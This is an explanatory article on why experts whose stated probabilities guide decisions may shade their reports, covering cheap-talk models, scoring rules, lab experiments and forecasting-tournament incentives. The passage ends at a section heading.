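# Strategic misreporting by experts whose stated probabilities guide decisions

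## What is strategic misreporting of a probability, and why would a decision invite it?

An expert misreports a probability strategically when she states a figure she doesn't believe in order to change what other people do or think. This can happen wherever one person acts on another's forecast, as when a government asks a hydrologist about floods or a firm asks a division manager about demand. Most of the theory comes from economics, but weather forecasters recognized a version of the problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that the systems for grading forecasts tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by predicting something other than what they thought would happen.

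Brier's forecasters adjusted their forecasts to get better grades. An expert whose forecast guides a decision has a further reason to misreport, because she may care about the consequences. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, points out that forecasts are most valuable when they change decisions, but that they also become hard to interpret in those cases. An optimistic forecast from an expert with a stake in the decision may convey information, be an attempt to sway the decision, or both.

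An expert's *credence* is the probability she actually gives to a claim, and her *report* is the probability or estimate she states. She is *shading* her report if she deliberately sets it above or below her credence.

### The flood barrier

Suppose a flood barrier costs 10 million euros and would prevent a loss of 100 million if the flood came. On average, the barrier pays for itself when the probability of the flood multiplied by 100 million is at least 10 million. So the government builds it if it is told the probability is 10% or more. That 10% is its *decision threshold*, the lowest probability at which the decision-maker takes the precaution. Meteorologists call this set-up the cost-loss model, in which the threshold is the cost divided by the loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, describes a ratio of one tenth as typical for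 people who use weather warnings.

The government asks an adviser, who thinks the probability of a flood is 7%. She weighs the loss from a flood twice as heavily as the government does, counting it as 200 million, so she would build if the probability were at least 5%.

The government will build the barrier if she reports 10%, but not if she reports her true estimate of 7%. By her valuation, the barrier provides protection worth 14 million and costs 10 million, so exaggerating by three percentage points gains her 4 million. By the government's valuation, it has paid 10 million for protection worth 7 million.

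Those 4 million are her *stake*, meaning what an expert gains or loses from the decision itself, apart from any payment for accuracy. Some stakes are improper. In Boutilier (2011), *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Others are an ordinary part of working life, like that of Cowgill's division manager, whose budget and headcount may grow if the firm expands. A stake can also be public-spirited. The same arithmetic applies if the flood adviser simply cares more than the treasury does about preventing drownings.

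Her *bias* is the gap between the decision she wants and the one the government would want with the same information. Here, she would build the barrier from a probability of 5% and the government from 10%, so she has a reason to misreport only when her credence falls between the two. At 3% neither of them wants a barrier, and at 12% both do, so she can say what she thinks. A stake can also lead an adviser to understate the probability. An adviser who weighed the loss half as heavily as the government would build only from 20%, and with a credence of 15% she would be tempted to say 9%.

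The threshold strengthens the temptation to exaggerate. The government builds nothing if the adviser reports a probability below 10% and the whole barrier if she reports 10%, so a small exaggeration can decide whether it gets built. If the government instead built a slightly taller barrier for every extra percentage point, a small exaggeration would change the height only slightly. An adviser who knows the threshold also knows how much she must exaggerate to get the barrier built.

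### What does not count as misreporting

A government that hears "10%" cannot tell from the number how the adviser arrived at it, and several of the possible ways are honest. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates consistency, which is the match between a forecaster's judgment and her forecast, from the match between the forecast and what then happened, and from the benefit to whoever used it. Strategic misreporting is a failure of consistency. An adviser who believes the chance of a flood is 7% and says 10% has misreported, even if the flood arrives next week. A colleague who says 30% for a valley that hardly ever floods, and sincerely believes it, has made a bad forecast but has not misreported.

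Experts who disagree, whether about the probability of a flood or the threshold for building, are therefore not misreporting, provided each says what she thinks. The adviser could honestly say "7%, and I think you should build at 5% or above". The government could then use her probability and ignore her opinion of what a flood costs. Shading the probability takes that freedom away, because the government would take the number as her estimate of the chance of a flood when it also reflects her valuation of the loss.

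An adviser who changes her mind is not misreporting either. Suppose she puts the probability of a flood at 7%, learns that a hydrologist she considers just as reliable puts it at 13%, and moves to 10%. Philosophers disagree about whether she should move. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends the view that equally well-placed thinkers should move towards each other when they disagree. Whether or not she should have moved, her credence is now 10%, and so is her report. If she had privately stayed at 7% and said 10% to avoid standing out, she would have been shading her report, though someone who heard only the 10% could not tell the difference.

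Overconfidence is a fault in the credence itself. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) described a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which experts stated 53% confidence in their accuracy but were right 23% of the time. Even those who said they were 100% sure were right in only about two cases out of three. On the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, economists compared the uncertainty that professional forecasters state with their later errors. The two were similar for short-run forecasts but not at horizons beyond a year. Such gaps could come from forecasters who are honestly too sure of themselves, or from forecasters who misreport, for example by saying 53% when they privately feel 23% sure.

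An adviser can also get the barrier built unintentionally by rounding, as when they think 7% and say "about 10%" out of habit. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, by Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, found that answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, clustered at multiples of 10 and 5 percent. The adviser's rounding may be a bit less likely than this suggests, because around half of the respondents gave more precise answers near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle of the scale.

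Some experts don't have a single number to report. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) considers forecasters whose belief is a range, such as a 60% to 80% chance of rain, and defines the truthful report as the whole range. By that definition, an adviser who believes the probability is somewhere from 4% to 12% misleads the government if she reports only 10%, the figure that gets the barrier built, although she can tell herself that 10% was within her range.

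These cases are hard to tell apart after the fact, and a long argument about construction projects shows why. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberate, from optimism, which is not. He thinks both affect most projects, with deliberate distortion likely to dominate in the big ones, where political pressure is greatest. His evidence includes the fact that projects systematically cost more and deliver less than planners forecast. A consultant also told him that he had asked an engineer why the cost estimates were always too low, and the engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

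The testimony is direct evidence of intent, but one secondhand remark can't show how common the practice is. The overruns are weaker evidence, because Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed that selection alone can produce the same pattern even when the original forecasts contain no systematic error. Suppose two tunnels will each cost 10 million, and honest engineers estimate 8 million for one and 12 million for the other. If the ministry builds only tunnels estimated to cost less than 10 million, the one it builds will overrun by 2 million, although the two estimates were right on average. Establishing shading requires some evidence of what the expert believed, which a comparison of forecasts with outcomes doesn't provide on its own.

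### Reasons to shade

The most obvious motive for misreporting is a stake in the decision, but an expert who doesn't care whether the barrier goes up can have others. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines three motives in a single model: bias, reputation, and competition to be the most accurate.

An expert who wants to seem well informed may misreport, because the report that makes her look good may differ from the one she believes. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) found pervasive misreporting in a laboratory experiment on this incentive. One participant received private information and sent a message to another, who also saw the outcome and judged how well informed the sender had been.

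In a short survey of forecasters' motives, Hoga and Lehmann (2026, *Time preference effects in forecasting*) note that a forecaster competing with others may try to stand out from the crowd, or may move towards it for fear of making the worst prediction.

The remaining motive is concern about how an audience will react. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith extend the cost-loss model to include the chance that people take no protective action even when warned. An adviser who expects the town to discount what she says might raise her stated probability to compensate. If she is more worried that a false alarm will make the town ignore her next warning, she might lower it.

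### Paying for accuracy

For an expert with no stake and no rivals there is a neat way to make honesty pay. Let X be 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't, and charge the adviser (X − r)² for a report of r. This is the quadratic loss, or Brier score, in the form that Hoga and Lehmann use for a single event. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double.) If the adviser's credence is p, she expects to lose

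p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), reflects her uncertainty about the flood and doesn't depend on r. Her expected penalty from stating r is therefore (r − p)² higher than it would be if she honestly stated p. This difference is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise.

Brier's own example fits the formula. It rained on three of his ten forecasting occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is twice (0.3 − 0.2)², because Brier added the squared errors for both rain and no rain.

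A *proper scoring rule* pays an expert according to her report and the outcome, so that if she has no stake in the decision, she maximises her expected payment by reporting her credence. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the government charged the adviser the absolute difference between her report r and the outcome, counted as 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her expected loss is p + r(1 − 2p), which is smallest at r = 0 whenever p is below one half. With a credence of 7%, she would do best to report that the flood was impossible. Charging her the squared difference instead removes the incentive to report an extreme probability.

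The guarantee covers only experts who care solely about their expected score. If the flood adviser is charged one million euros times the quadratic loss, raising her report from 7% to 10% costs her 900 euros in expectation, but it could secure a barrier worth 4 million euros to her. The guarantee also fails when nobody will ever observe the outcome, because the report can't be scored.

### If the government sees it coming

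So far the government has believed the adviser. Suppose it realises that she says "10%" whenever her credence is anywhere from 5% to 10%, and that all credences in that range are equally likely. Her average credence when she says "10%" is then about 7.5%, and the government does better not to build the barrier. Once the adviser realises that "10%" no longer gets the barrier built, she may say "12%" instead. She would also say "12%" when she honestly believed it, so the government then has to reconsider what credence "12%" indicates.

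Economists call a point where this chase stops an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only her own. In equilibrium, the government reads the adviser's words as well as anyone could, given how she chooses them, and she could not get a better result by choosing them differently, given how the government reads them. A trusting government and an adviser who shades her reports whenever it suits her are not in equilibrium, because the government would gain by trusting her less. Boutilier remarks that a decision-maker who knows the expert's interests could correct for them, but that doing so turns the request for a forecast into a game and generally leaves the decision-maker uncertain about what the expert believes.

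## How much can be learned from an adviser who wants a different decision?

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't, sends a message about it, and is affected by the resulting decision. The message is *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it doesn't itself change the adviser's payoff and the decision-maker can't check it when she receives it. She knows how the adviser's wishes differ from her own and allows for this. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the adviser conveys only a range in which the truth lies, even if the adviser knows the exact figure.

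Their decision-maker chooses from a continuous range. Suppose the government is deciding how much flood protection to build, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most it would ever want). The adviser's credence is x, and before she speaks the government considers every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely. The government wants the level of protection, a, to equal x, and its loss is the squared error (a − x)². The adviser wants a little more protection than the government does, whatever x is. Her loss is (a − x − b)², where b is her bias. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case, and most of the later literature uses it because it can be solved by hand.

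### Why exact figures can't survive

Suppose the bias is 0.05. If the government took the adviser at her word, then with a credence of 0.30 she would say 0.35 and get the protection she wanted. If the government learned to subtract 0.05 from everything she said, she would say 0.40 instead. Subtracting more doesn't help, because under any code that lets the government recover her exact credence, she gains by sending the message for a credence 0.05 higher. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) give this as the reason no equilibrium can be fully revealing in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of the theory and the experiments.

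An adviser who wants a different decision can still report a range honestly, because ranges rule out small exaggerations. Suppose the decision-maker responds only to "low", "medium" and "high". An adviser whose credence is in the middle of the medium range would like slightly more protection than "medium" gets her, but "high" would get her far too much, so she truthfully says "medium".

The boundaries between the ranges have to be in the right places for this to work. When the government hears a range, its best response is the midpoint. An adviser whose credence is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, since otherwise advisers just to one side of it would switch. Call three successive boundaries s, t and u. An adviser at t wants t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

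t + b = ½ [ (s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2 ]

This rearranges to

u − t = (t − s) + 4b

so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w and there are N ranges, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total has to equal 1. The lowest range needs a positive width, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest range has width 0.4/3, or 0.133, and the others have widths 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. The government builds 0.067 when it hears "low", 0.30 when it hears "medium" and 0.733 when it hears "high".

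Battaglini, Lai and colleagues give the decision-maker's expected squared error in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the number of ranges and b is the adviser's bias. With three ranges and a bias of 0.05, the error is 0.0159. With no advice, the government would build 0.5 every time, and the error would be 1/12, or 0.0833. The adviser's three vague words therefore remove about four fifths of the error, even though both sides know that she would exaggerate if she could.

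| Bias (b) | Most ranges possible | Width of the top range | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.0159 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.0365 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is 0.25 or more, the adviser cannot credibly distinguish even two ranges, so she can convey nothing. Even if she knows that the town is about to flood, the government will ignore her warning because she would want to give it in too many other circumstances.

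### The alarming word is the vaguest

In the three-range example, "high" covers every credence from 0.467 to 1. That is four times the width of "low", so the average squared error is sixteen times as large when the government hears "high". The higher ranges have to be wider because the adviser always wants more protection than the government would choose, and she avoids the next word up only if it would get her too much. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, shows that the pattern extends beyond the uniform case when the bias is small, though it depends on which states are common. The adviser may describe all states about equally precisely if high ones are more likely than low ones, but her descriptions of high states become even less precise if those states are rare, as one hopes catastrophes are.

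The reverse is true of an adviser known to want less protection than the government. She reassures across a wide range of flood probabilities and warns only within a narrow one, so the government learns a good deal from her warnings.

The vagueness also hurts the adviser. The government's choice is right on average, so her expected loss is the government's 0.0159 plus b², or 0.0184. If she could bind herself to state her exact credence, the government would always build x, and she would lose only 0.0025. But she can't, and promising to be honest doesn't help, because the promise is cheap talk too.

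In the model, the adviser's bias therefore reduces the detail she conveys, but it doesn't fool anyone on average. The model doesn't predict exaggerated language either. Since she faces no penalty for choosing one word over another, the three messages could just as well be "7%", "30%" and "73%", or three colours. The government learns what they mean from how she uses them.

The flood barrier in the original example was a yes-or-no decision, so only two messages matter, "build" and "don't build". The adviser says "build" whenever her credence is at least 5%, but the government wants a barrier only from 10%. It should follow her advice to build if her average credence when she gives it is at least 10%. Suppose every credence from 0 to 20% is equally likely. The average is then 12.5%, so the government builds whenever she says to, even when her credence is 7%. If credences run only from 0 to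 12%, the average is 8.5% and the government ignores her. The town is then left unprotected even when her credence is 11%, at which she and the government would both want the barrier.

### Babbling

A bias of 0.05 allows at most three ranges, but there is also an equilibrium with two ranges and one in which the adviser conveys nothing, which economists call a *babbling* equilibrium. In that equilibrium, her words have no connection with what she knows, so the government ignores them, which leaves her no reason to choose them carefully. Blume and colleagues explain that babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

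In the uniform-quadratic case, both sides do best on average with the largest possible number of ranges, and Crawford and Sobel argued that people would tend to settle on that number. This is an assumption about how people coordinate, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that equilibria with ranges exist, and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.) So a government that ignores its flood experts may be responding sensibly to their bias, or the two may be stuck in a pattern that is worse for both and that neither can change alone.

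### When lying is costly or some people believe it

In practice, advisers with a stake in the decision seem to exaggerate, not just to be vague. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, point to financial analysts, whose overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors. They show that the theory produces exaggeration if it is changed to assume either that some listeners believe whatever they hear or that lying makes the adviser worse off.

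Suppose a forecaster announces how high a river will rise, and each household prepares for the level it expects. She wants households to prepare, on average, for half a metre more than they would if they knew her true forecast. A quarter of them are credulous and take her announcement literally, while the rest understand her incentives. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues derive, she exaggerates by her bias (0.5 metres) divided by the credulous share (0.25), which is two metres. If she expects three metres of water, she announces five. The credulous households prepare for five metres, and the others subtract two and prepare for three. The average is 3.5 metres, as she wanted.

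The informed households learn the precise level, which they could never learn from an adviser using only cheap talk. The credulous households are harmed because they believe the adviser's inflated figure. If only a tenth of the town were credulous, she would add five metres instead of two, so credulous households are misled more when there are fewer of them.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser's bias makes her worse off, so she would like to remove it. When listeners are credulous, she gets exactly the decision she wants and has no reason to remove it. Kartik and colleagues conclude that regulation may then be justified, for example by requiring financial firms to separate their research from their investment banking.

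The river example depends on having no upper limit, since a forecaster can always add another metre, whereas probabilities stop at 1. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analyses a scale with an upper limit and an adviser for whom lying is a burden. The burden may come from audits and penalties, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying, and Kartik assumes that it rises ever more steeply as the lie grows. In the equilibria he studies, an adviser with a low credence overstates it, but each low credence has its own inflated report, so the government can work out the true credence. Near the top, there is too little room to inflate, so advisers with quite different high credences make the same extreme reports and the government can't tell them apart. As the burden of lying shrinks, the inflation becomes extreme and a wider range of credences leads to the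 same reports. If the burden is very large, the reports are close to the truth.

If everyone with a credence of 0.20 says 0.30, the government will read an honest 0.20 as something lower. Kartik notes that the adviser therefore bears the burden of lying without deceiving anybody, because the government expects inflation and would underestimate the danger if she stopped. So inflated numbers alone aren't evidence that a decision-maker was misled; one would also need to know how the decision-maker interpreted them.

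### What people do in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher can set what the adviser knows and wants. The standard test is Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006). Their subjects, mostly undergraduates at UCLA, played in pairs over computer terminals, and no two people were paired more than once. The computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who told the receiver "The number I received is" followed by any of the five, true or not. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most when the action matched the number, while senders earned the most when it exceeded the number by a fixed bias, which both players knew.

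The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 subjects and used biases of 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. Because the possible numbers are two apart, a sender with a bias of 0.5 gains nothing by lying, so theory allows complete honesty. At 1.2, the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the number is 1 or 3, or is 5, 7 or 9. At 2, the sender can only separate 1 from the other numbers, and at 4 she can convey nothing. Cai and Wang used correlations to measure how much information got through, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation.

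| Bias | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: actual | Number and action: predicted | Number and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The central prediction did well, since less information got through as the bias grew. But for every bias above 0.5, senders' messages were more truthful than predicted. With the largest bias, messages were predicted to carry no information, yet when the message was 5, the true number averaged 3.25. It equaled 1 in 44% of cases and 9 in only 5%. Playing for 31 rounds didn't eliminate this excess truthfulness.

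With the largest bias, the senders' extra honesty didn't help the receivers. Receivers earned 65.8 points a round on average, but would have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. They did worse because they believed too much of what they heard. The senders, who had the incentive to lie, gained instead, much as in the models with credulous listeners. They earned 36.9 points rather than the predicted 29.5.

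Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, ran a similar game with 60 Caltech students, using the numbers 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. With a bias of 2, theory again predicts no communication, but they found correlations of around 0.3. They sorted the senders by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. About 18% told the truth. Another 25% added the bias, which is the best lie to tell someone who believes you, and another 25% added more, as if they expected the receiver to discount the message. The remaining senders played the equilibrium strategy or responded well to how receivers actually behaved. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan and again found more truth-telling than theory predicts, although behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three numbers.

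People may tell so much truth because they dislike lying, in which case experts might be more trustworthy than the theory implies. Wang and colleagues tracked some senders' eyes and found that their pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or just mental effort. Effort looks more likely, because when the bias was largest, senders who looked longer at the receiver's payoffs lied more.

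Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. Senders worked in teams of two and exchanged opinions about how to play, which revealed what they expected receivers to do. The same people also did a task in which they could misreport without a receiver. Most of the truthful messages were the ones that would earn the sender the most if the receiver acted as the sender expected, and those expectations were often wrong. Honesty in the solitary task did not predict honesty in the game well. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on experts' scruples, because an expert who knows her audience better could correct a mistaken expectation, and one who has advised the same ministry for twenty years has had time to learn how it reads her reports.

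The theory's least successful prediction is that advisers will report ranges. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) sum up 25 years of experiments. They find solid support for the claim that diverging interests reduce communication, but little or none for messages that divide the scale into ranges. People mostly take the true number and add something to it. This looks more like Kartik's inflated language than Crawford and Sobel's vague words, at least among students playing for small sums.

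### Catastrophes fit the model badly

All these models assume that the decision-maker knows the size of the adviser's bias. That is reasonable for a stockbroker on commission, but a government may not know whether an expert on pandemics or nuclear war weighs the loss of life more heavily than it does, wants funding for her field, or has no agenda. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be honest or to add ten percentage points, and she says 30%. If it considered all credences equally likely before she spoke, its best guess of hers is 25%, halfway between 20% and 30%. That is too low if she is honest and too high if she isn't. Her saying "I am not exaggerating" wouldn't help, because she could say it in either case.

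Experimental evidence suggests that it is hard to learn from advisers whose motives are hidden. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private information about their own preferences sent messages to the same receiver. They exaggerated from the start, and increasingly so as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Cai and Wang had found no such increase when the receiver knew the sender's bias. Competition between the two senders may also have increased the exaggeration, so the difference can't be attributed to hidden motives alone.

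The models also give the adviser knowledge that nobody has about an unprecedented catastrophe. But when Cai and Wang gave senders only a noisy signal of the number, the results hardly changed. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, even finds that an adviser who has to pay for her information passes on everything she learns, because she wouldn't pay for distinctions she couldn't convey. Disagreement about how much she knows, which Kawamura (2013) models in *Confidence and Competence in Communication*, is a bigger problem. If the government considers her less reliable than she considers herself, it will respond to her warnings less than she thinks it should. She then has a reason to exaggerate even if both of them want the same protection against the same danger.

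To decide what "high" means, the government also needs to know how often an adviser would have a high credence in the first place. For river floods, it can consult decades of records. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the adviser and the government may disagree about that frequency before she reports anything, and the theory has no agreed midpoint for them to use.

The deterrents to exaggeration are probably weak. A flood forecaster who keeps predicting five metres when the water reaches three will be found out within a few winters. But an expert who believes the chance of a catastrophe this century is 2% and says 10% will probably never be exposed, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The remaining deterrents are the effort of making the higher figure look credible, her own dislike of lying, and any fear for her reputation among colleagues who can't check the number either.

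## Why would an adviser with no stake in the decision still shade the number?

An expert who fears for her reputation may avoid exaggerating, but the same fear can lead her to misreport in other ways. Suppose the flood adviser doesn't care whether the barrier gets built and only wants people to think she is good at forecasting. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, showed that such an adviser usually has a reason to report something other than what she believes, even though her belief is her best guess at the truth.

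*Reputational cheap talk* is cheap talk by an expert who wants to be thought well informed. In the model, an audience hears her report, later sees what happened, and uses both to judge how good her private information was. Her reward depends only on that judgment.

### Evidence of 8, a belief of 4, a forecast of 2

Suppose a forecaster has to predict how far next month's rainfall will be from the average, which everybody knows. Her private evidence points to 8 centimetres above average. The typical error in this evidence is as large as the typical variation in rainfall, so she should weight the evidence and the average equally, which makes her honest forecast 4 centimetres above average.

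If the audience takes her forecasts as honest, it can double them to work out what her evidence was. When she forecasts 4 centimetres, the audience infers that her evidence pointed to 8, and later compares that 8 with the actual rainfall, because talented forecasters have evidence that is close to the truth. But she expects 4 centimetres herself, so she expects her evidence to look wrong. She would rather the audience thought it had pointed to 4, and she can give that impression by forecasting 2. In general, her best deviation from honesty is to pretend that her evidence equalled her best estimate.

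This shading can't last if the audience understands it. If the audience learned to multiply her forecasts by four, she would say 1 instead of 2. However the audience interprets her forecasts, she prefers to give one that indicates weaker evidence than she has. Her exact figures therefore can't be relied on, as with Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, although here the forecaster and her audience don't disagree about any decision.

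She can still credibly say whether her evidence points above or below average. Suppose rainfall has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and an audience that hears only "above" should expect 2.8 centimetres more than average. If every forecaster with above-average evidence announces 2.8, that is too low for one who believes 4 and too high for one who believes 1. The errors cancel out, so the forecasts are no longer shaded in one direction, and comparing them with outcomes would reveal no bias. But the forecasts are coarse, because forecasters with different beliefs announce the same number. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that testing directly for the lost information would require access to the forecaster's private information, which researchers rarely have.

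The 2 and the 2.8 are therefore predictions for different audiences. A forecaster moderates her number if her audience takes her at her word, and she becomes vague if the audience expects her to shade it.

The forecaster can report honestly in special cases. If nobody had any idea what rainfall to expect, nothing would pull her estimate away from her evidence, so she could report it truthfully. She could also do so if her evidence were either exactly right or worthless, because no figure other than the one it indicates would have any real chance of being correct. Outside such cases, Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that full honesty is impossible for almost any prior beliefs and any way of valuing reputation.

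### Rare events

An adviser may be tempted to shade her number towards what the audience already expects, which is a problem when the event is rare. Suppose everybody initially puts the probability of a flood at 5%, and an expert has private evidence that points to either "flood" or "no flood" and is right 80% of the time. If it points to "flood", her credence should rise to about 17%. The government would want to know this, since its decision threshold is 10%.

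Even with evidence of a flood, the adviser thinks there is an 83% chance of no flood, and she will look better informed if her report matches the outcome. She therefore says "no flood" whatever her evidence. The audience knows this and learns nothing, so the government still puts the chance of a flood at 5% and doesn't build. Saying "17%" wouldn't help her, because only evidence of a flood could produce that figure, and the audience would think less of her if the flood never came. With evidence of this quality, she can be honest only if the probability of a flood before she speaks is between 20% and 80%.

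*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes a version of this problem in which evidence varies in strength, as real evidence does. The expert can credibly send at most two distinct messages. They convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength, and she can convey nothing if the audience is already confident enough of the answer. A government with a threshold of 10% needs to know the strength, since "more likely than we thought" could mean 6% or 60%.

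Consulting more experts one after another may not solve this. Suppose a flood has a 50% chance of happening, each expert's evidence is right 80% of the time, and the first two honestly say "flood". A third expert whose evidence points to no flood would still put the probability of a flood at 80%, so she says "flood" too, and so does everyone after her. The first two have about a 6% chance of both being wrong, and if they are, every later expert repeats the mistake. In *Professional advice*, learning likewise stops after a finite number of experts, before the audience is sure of the truth.

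### Experts who know how good they are

We have assumed so far that the expert knows no more about her ability than the audience does. An expert who has privately tested her methods may know more, and she may then shade her number in the opposite direction.

Suppose an able rainfall forecaster has precise evidence and should give it 80% of the weight, while a mediocre one should give hers 50%. If both have evidence of 8, their honest forecasts are 6.4 and 4. Bold forecasts are therefore a sign of ability, and the mediocre forecaster can look better by saying 6.4. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that experts want to exaggerate in this case if the audience takes their forecasts as honest best estimates. If the audience instead expects raw evidence, experts still want to moderate what they report, although abler ones do so less.

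Neither bias can push every report in the same direction once the audience allows for it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, abler experts tend to look too cautious because they send the same messages as weaker colleagues whose beliefs are less extreme.

One benefit of experts privately knowing their own ability is that, in the examples, some information always reaches the audience, even about events it considers very unlikely. If only the most able experts are confident enough to warn of a flood that everyone else gives a 5% chance, the warning is evidence of ability and partly protects the expert's reputation even if the flood doesn't come.

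### Contests

Ottaviani and Sørensen found that wanting to be thought better than rivals has no effect on how much experts stand out from each other, provided that their errors are independent and each cares about the average of her possible rankings. The proof doesn't cover a prize that goes entirely to the top performer, but their other 2006 theory deals with a contest of that kind.

In a contest between many rainfall forecasters with equally good evidence, the prize goes to whoever is closest. A forecaster who says *m* wins if the rainfall is *m*, but she has to share the prize with everyone else who said *m*. She therefore wants a figure that is likely to be right and that few others will choose. Since everybody's forecast leans towards the average, she has fewer rivals further from it.

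Suppose each rival gives weight *w* to her own evidence and the rest to the average. If the rainfall is *m*, their forecasts cluster around *wm*. Measuring rainfall in standard deviations, a forecaster with evidence *s* then chooses *m* to maximise

−(m − s/2)² + (1 − w)²m² / (2w²)

where the first term reflects how likely *m* is and the second how few rivals she would share it with. The maximum is where 2m − s = (1 − w)²m/w². In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so m = ws, and the equation reduces to w² + w = 1. The solution is about 0.618, compared with the honest weight of 0.5.

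In the contest, a forecaster with evidence of 8 forecasts 4.9 instead of the 4 she believes. With the same evidence and belief, the forecaster who wanted to impress a trusting audience said 2. The contest also loses less information, because an audience that understands it can divide 4.9 by 0.618 to recover the 8.

Online forecasting platforms run contests in which volunteers predict elections, wars and technological progress. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions and prizes for the top three. One forecaster, who knew the true probability distribution for every question, competed against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time if she answered honestly, 16.2% if she distorted one answer, and 17.3% if she distorted two. The incentive to distort a single answer was much weaker with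 about ten questions, because luck mattered less.

They also found a problem that has nothing to do with prizes. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, but they counted only the time until it actually resolved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister resigns in exactly two weeks, and otherwise she stays all year. A forecaster states p for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, zero. If the minister resigns, those two weeks are the whole question and the penalty is (1 − p)². If she stays, they are only 2 of 52 weeks. The expected penalty is

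0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is smallest when p is about 74%. Reporting 74% instead of the honest 10% cuts the expected penalty by more than two thirds. The rule is therefore not proper, and the distortion can be even larger. For a question lasting two years, Sempere and Lawsen calculated that a forecaster who believed 1% could do best by entering 100%.

How much this affected real forecasts is less clear. Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started too high and fell, as the rule would encourage, but they doubt the forecasters did this consciously, and it is only one question. They have clearer evidence from a CSET-Foretell forecaster ranked in the top 1%. He wrote in a comment on a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't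 care about his score.

A simple fix for the flaw is to weight each forecast by its share of the time the question was originally scheduled to stay open. Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and had raised it during an earlier government-funded tournament, where other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. For the prizes, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, though they concede this won't help if forecasters mainly want the prestige of a high rank.

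### Avoiding the wrong company

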